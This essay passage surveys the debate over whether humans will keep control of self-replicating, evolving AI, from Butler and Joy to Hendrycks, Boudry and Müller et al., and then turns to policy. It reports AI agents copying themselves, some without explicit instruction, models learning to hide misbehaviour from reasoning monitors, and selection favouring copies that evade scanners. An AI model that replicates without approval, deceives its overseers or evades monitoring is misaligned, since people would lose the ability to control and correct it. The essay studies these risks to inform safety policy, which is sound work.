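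The relationship between general ability and replication ability isn't exact. GPT-5.4 did no better than Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test, although it is presumably the stronger model for most purposes. Comparing models released at different times also can't show which of their many improvements mattered. A better experiment would be to train two versions of a model to be equally good at ordinary computer work, but also train one to be bad at replication or to refuse it. If that version remained useful, the two abilities would be easier to separate than the current figures suggest.

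The tests also measured what agents could do when people told them to replicate. An agent that can copy itself may never do so unasked, just as programmers who could write a worm usually don't. That possibility is more reassuring about accidents than about misuse, because a criminal could still tell the agent to replicate.

The models that are best at copying themselves are often too large to run on the computers that are easiest to take over, which limits the danger for now. This protection weakens as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter as many parameters as the older Qwen3.5-122B, but it copied itself successfully more often.

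## Whether people would keep control of reproduction

In the tests of self-copying agents, people chose the models, gave the instructions and stopped the experiments. Writers have asked since 1863 whether people would keep making such decisions.

### From Butler to Joy

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines gain power over people by being useful. People keep improving their machines, come to need them more, and spend more of their lives tending them. He expected machines to end up as far above people as people are above horses and dogs. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was no longer possible, people had already lost control. But he also thought the machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would depend on people as people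 depend on animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with a passage from Butler's article.

Around 1990, Doyne Farmer, one of the two researchers who had advised Ray to use a virtual machine, and Alletta Belin wrote an essay on the evolution of artificial life. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms would at first need people's help to reproduce and evolve but could later modify themselves and manage alone, so people should try to shape this evolution early.

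Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, welcomed some loss of control in his 1994 book *Out of Control*. He argued that beehives, ecosystems and economies adapt well and keep producing new things because nobody directs them, but that this also makes them hard to predict, understand or steer. He concluded that people who want machines as complex as living things have to give up some control over them. Ray made much the same argument for his wild organisms.

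Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in the 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products could copy themselves. Grey goo was one of his examples. He also expected that small groups with the right knowledge could use these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations. He proposed giving up some kinds of research altogether.

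Butler and Kelly described people handing over control because they get something for it. Joy was more concerned with accidents and malice, which can take control away from people who want to keep it.

### Hendrycks on competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opened the current dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some spread more than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

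Hendrycks then argues that competition will make people give up control. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions will beat one that doesn't, and eventually AI systems will develop their own successors. A new generation might take minutes, so millions or billions of generations could fit into a human lifetime. By then, what people want would matter less than how fast each system spreads, and he expects deceptive and power-seeking systems to spread faster than honest ones.

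He calls such systems selfish in a broad sense. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an AI that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Tractors would also count as selfish under this definition, because they replaced farm workers. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but also makes the conclusion less alarming.

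### The case that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces", which compares evolving populations along several dimensions instead of just asking whether they evolve by natural selection. On several of these dimensions, AI development is far from a textbook case of it.

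| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between generations | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Companies also borrow each other's ideas |
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation | Largely engineers who expect a certain effect |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction | People's preferences |

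Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and call a domesticated population feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release. GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models.

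Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems that show signs of selfishness in much the same way. They don't claim that domesticated systems are always safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could breed AI to kill.

Market competition needn't make technology more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works. But they note that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. This sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties.

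They argue that AI systems that improved themselves would probably choose their own changes with foresight, so their evolution still wouldn't be blind. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because neither natural selection nor people would be in charge.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They think such systems may appear soon and could bring about a "major transition", a change in what kind of thing evolves, like the origin of cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight other such transitions in nearly four billion years.

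The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, such as Tierra, in which whatever spreads best reproduces. Boudry and Friederich say people are in the breeder's position now. Müller and colleagues think current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a changed version of one of them, and tests the result.

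They also think the breeder's control over AI will weaken. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, so farmers could do it for centuries without losing control of their herds. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which a system could also use to deceive them or escape. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, says that thousands of years of breeding have made animals more controllable, while selection for intelligence will make AI less so.

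The comparison omits working dogs. Shepherds have long bred dogs that are both clever and obedient, which was possible because a disobedient dog is easy to spot. Müller and colleagues' argument is strongest for abilities that help a system hide its disobedience from the people selecting it.

A replicator doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of much more intelligent animals so that they bite others and pass it on. Its ancestors had a very long time to adapt to mammals, so rabies doesn't show that such manipulation evolves quickly. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could also do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

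Müller and colleagues also warn that incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program are loose, and ten have an inherited difference that hides them from a scanner. If each scan removes 99% of the others, the first leaves about 100 ordinary copies and ten hidden ones, raising the hidden share from 0.1% to 9%. A second scan raises it to about 91%. Scanning cannot select for anything if all the copies are identical.

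### Boudry's commentary and the reply

Boudry answered in a long essay, which he later condensed into a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he objects that people still set the tests that decide which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduce. None of the agents copies itself in the wild. He adds that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without finding them any harder to control.

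The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, however strong it becomes, so its skill can't help it evade its owner. Developers select AI agents for skill at operating computers, which could help an agent do so, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to want systems that understand their own situation.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) focuses on the limits of testing. Developers can judge a complex system only by what it does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

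Boudry replied that breeders always had to judge animals by outward traits. That is true, but a company may run the same AI model in millions of places, so a badly bred model could hurt many more people than a badly bred dog, which can hurt only those it meets.

The reply also says that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorisation, citing the tests by the Fudan group and Palisade. This somewhat overstates the evidence. The Fudan group reports some cases of copying without an explicit instruction, but in all other cases both groups told their agents to copy themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition for evolution. Computers would have to replicate with no human help and keep getting better at it, and no test has shown both.

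The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that real deception has to benefit the deceiver, and that a language model gains nothing from lying because its future copies don't depend on whether the lie succeeds. He thinks such models only imitate the deceptive people in their training data. Boudry and Friederich had already objected that the argument from deception is circular, because an AI would need to be selfish before it had any reason to hide its selfishness from its breeders.

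In Charles Ofria's experiment in Avida, selection on test results produced behaviour that misled the tester, even though the organisms had no motives. The same happened with GenProg, whose programs never copied themselves, so it can also happen in a breeder scenario.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that caution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led people to burn more fossil fuel, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop meant to prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency. The principle cannot settle this dispute because it applies only to cost-effective measures, and the two sides disagree partly about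 which measures those are.

### Decades of worms and viruses

Boudry's most concrete argument is that computer viruses, which he calls the closest thing to feral AI, have been in the wild for decades without causing a real catastrophe. Somebody writes a new virus and gains a temporary advantage, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer. He expects the same of feral AI, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt it down.

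But, as Ray pointed out, viruses and worms hardly evolve by themselves, and people write the new versions. Boudry and Friederich likewise class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they reproduce without any source of variation. Boudry notes that some do change their code each time they copy themselves. Usually this only changes the virus's disguise, which changes again in the next copy, so a virus that happens to evade a scanner doesn't reliably pass on the disguise that worked.

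The history of malware therefore shows that defenders can usually keep up with human programmers, but it is weaker evidence about a population that produces its own improvements. Existing defences would probably be enough if those improvements came more slowly than new viruses do now, but defenders have no experience with a faster pace. In Anthropic's experiment with inherited notes, a small model's success rate almost doubled within five generations, though nobody was trying to stop it.

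Catastrophe is also a high threshold, which even a botnet as large as Kimwolf did not reach. Boudry concedes that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of his essay, notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

He finds reassurance in biology, where parasites rarely kill off their hosts. But some do, especially when they have several host species and can survive the loss of one. Biologists think a skin fungus has wiped out dozens of amphibian species. Also, a feral program's host would be the computer, not its owner. Selection might favour programs that keep computers running, but it wouldn't protect the owners in the same way. Müller and colleagues worry that an efficient replicator would eventually divert resources that people need, which it could do without damaging any computers.

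### Who does the selecting

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. They think the situation resembles ecology more than animal husbandry, because anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a website's operators may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for skill at attacks.

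Boudry replies that people are still breeding AI even if many of them do it without a common plan, as thousands of medieval farmers did with their crops. He thinks the breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same selfish direction. AI that criminals breed for attacks would be harmful, but the harm would come from the criminals' intentions rather than from blind evolution.

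He is right that this isn't blind selection, but each of these breeders controls only their own copies. A feral version, unlike a bred one, would survive even if everyone running it wanted to get rid of it.

Records of whether a person or another copy started each copy could help settle this, but neither side offers such figures. If people deliberately started nearly all the running copies of popular agents, Boudry's description would fit. The ecosystem scenario would have begun if other copies started a growing share of them and versions that were better at starting copies became more common.

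### What the market rewards

Hendrycks expects competition to reward deceptive and power-seeking AI. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system's behaviour fits what people want. Customers dislike disobedient products, so companies have a reason to improve them.

Air travel became safer largely because people notice crashes. Companies would have less reason to remove a fault that customers can't see, and removing only the visible part could make matters worse. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

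Better scores on alignment tests could therefore mean that the models are more obedient, or only that developers have selected the ones that do well on those tests. Outside evaluators could tell which by keeping some tests secret and never letting developers select on the results. Boudry's view would gain support if newer and more capable models also improved on the secret tests. Improvement only on the known tests would suggest that the breeders were losing control.

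### Dependence as a means of control

Lo and Zhao examine Butler's idea that machines would be kind because they depended on people. In their model, an AI lineage consists of many copies that share the same files and equipment, so a single failure can stop them all. Aligned copies use some of their resources to help people, while self-directed copies use everything to reproduce. If all lineages benefit equally from this help, a lineage that provides it falls behind. But if people restore the helpful copies first after a failure, helping gives a lineage some protection against such failures.

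An example with invented numbers shows how. In a normal month, each self-directed copy becomes two and each aligned copy becomes 1.5 on average. One month in ten there is a failure, after which people restore all the aligned copies and none of the others. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal month and by f in a month with a failure. Its long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms:

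0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

A lineage grows fastest when f is 0.4, at about 55% a month. A fully aligned lineage grows by about 44%, and one with no aligned copies disappears at the first failure. Selection therefore favours a lineage that is helpful 40% of the time, even if no copy cares about people.

The result is fragile. If 31% of the self-directed copies also come back after a failure, because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves, the best share of aligned copies is zero. Lo and Zhao also find in their general model that no alignment survives if people are too poor at recognising helpful copies or if AI is too good at recovering alone.

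People may also stop checking which copies are helpful, because checking takes time and everybody shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Punishing self-directed copies works only within a certain range, because weak penalties don't deter them and very strong ones give them more to gain by faking obedience or evading control. Even when conditions in the model favour some alignment, there may be too little for people to survive. These results follow from assumptions, not observations of real AI populations, but they turn Butler's remark into conditions that people could check.

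### How soon anyone would notice

Boudry expects defenders to find feral AI before it does widespread harm, but removing it would get much harder the longer they took to notice it. If a population doubled every five days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become 64 in a month and about 262,000 in three months. Removing 64 copies would be a small job, but defenders might never finish removing 262,000.

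Shoch and Hupp discovered their runaway worm the next morning because it had crashed dozens of computers. A program that did no visible damage could last much longer, and if it varied, selection would favour the copies that attracted the least attention. But a replicator that carried a large AI model would make the conspicuous transfers that O'Reilly described, and whoever paid for its electricity might investigate.

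Neither side estimates the delay. Researchers could measure it by placing harmless, marked programs on the networks of consenting organisations without telling their security staff. The test would need to include home devices too. If the typical delay were shorter than a few doubling times, Boudry's confidence would be reasonable for the kinds of program tested.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, lists self-replicating models among the risks in its preamble but doesn't ban them.

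In December 2024, Fudan researchers announced that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, could already replicate themselves. Neither company could have recalled the downloaded copies. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines on AI by the end of 2026, and gave unauthorised self-replication as an example.

The Beijing wording forbids the ability to self-copy. Removing that ability would make agents less useful, because they use much the same skills to install other software. Training a model to refuse to copy itself would preserve more of its usefulness, but once its files are public, anyone with some skill can train the refusal away. A rule against the act of copying without approval would let agents keep these skills, but somebody would have to detect the copying.

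### Central control

Müller and colleagues want humans to have control over AI reproduction that is centralised and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out some ordinary uses of AI. Lo and Zhao say that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. If one person took a minute to approve each copy, approving them all would take almost seven days without a break.

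Under a more practical rule, people would approve a set number of copies, on named computers, until a certain date. If the agents couldn't change this limit, it would work like the supply of imported chips that a self-replicating factory needs to copy itself. Agents could start copies quickly within the limit but couldn't exceed it.

Centralisation would also give a few companies or officials power over everyone else's AI and remove the many independent breeders whose variety Boudry considers a protection.

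Complete control is no longer possible for models whose files are already public. Governments could still regulate the computers that run them. This might work for a model as large as GLM-5.2, which would be hard to run outside a data centre, but it would not work for models small enough to run on a home computer.

### Approval and registration of copies

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the breeder and ecosystem scenarios are too vague for regulators to use. They propose checking each system for five properties: whether it can start new copies, whether changes persist in later copies, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. A model might pass every ordinary safety test and still be part of a system that has all five.

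Developers of high-impact systems would record the descent of models and of their instructions, memories and tools. Variants would carry a revocable digital signature. Agents could not rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to test beforehand that they could shut the system down.

Keeping records is fairly easy because software can do it, but requiring approval is more of a burden. Rana and Singh describe an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. If a person had to approve every new version, the agent would lose most of the benefit of learning on the job. The ban on renting computers would also prohibit Dogariu and Pouwelse's seedbox network.

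A signature protects only computers that check it. A company can refuse to run unsigned agents, but a cheap TV box won't check for signatures, and anyone with a model's public files can run the model without one. Registration would still make feral copies easier to find on well-managed networks, because an unregistered agent would stand out.

### Bans on release and on publishing model files

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The ban would prevent little useful work, since few useful jobs require a program that spreads without anyone's permission. It wouldn't deter a determined criminal, but it would forbid careless experiments like Robert Morris's.

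Governments could go further and stop companies from publishing the files of capable models. This is the only one of these measures that would keep central control of new models possible, and only as long as nobody stole the files. It would also have some of the most serious drawbacks, because small companies would have to rent AI from large ones and outside researchers could no longer examine the models directly. Models already published would remain in circulation, and their owners could go on improving them.
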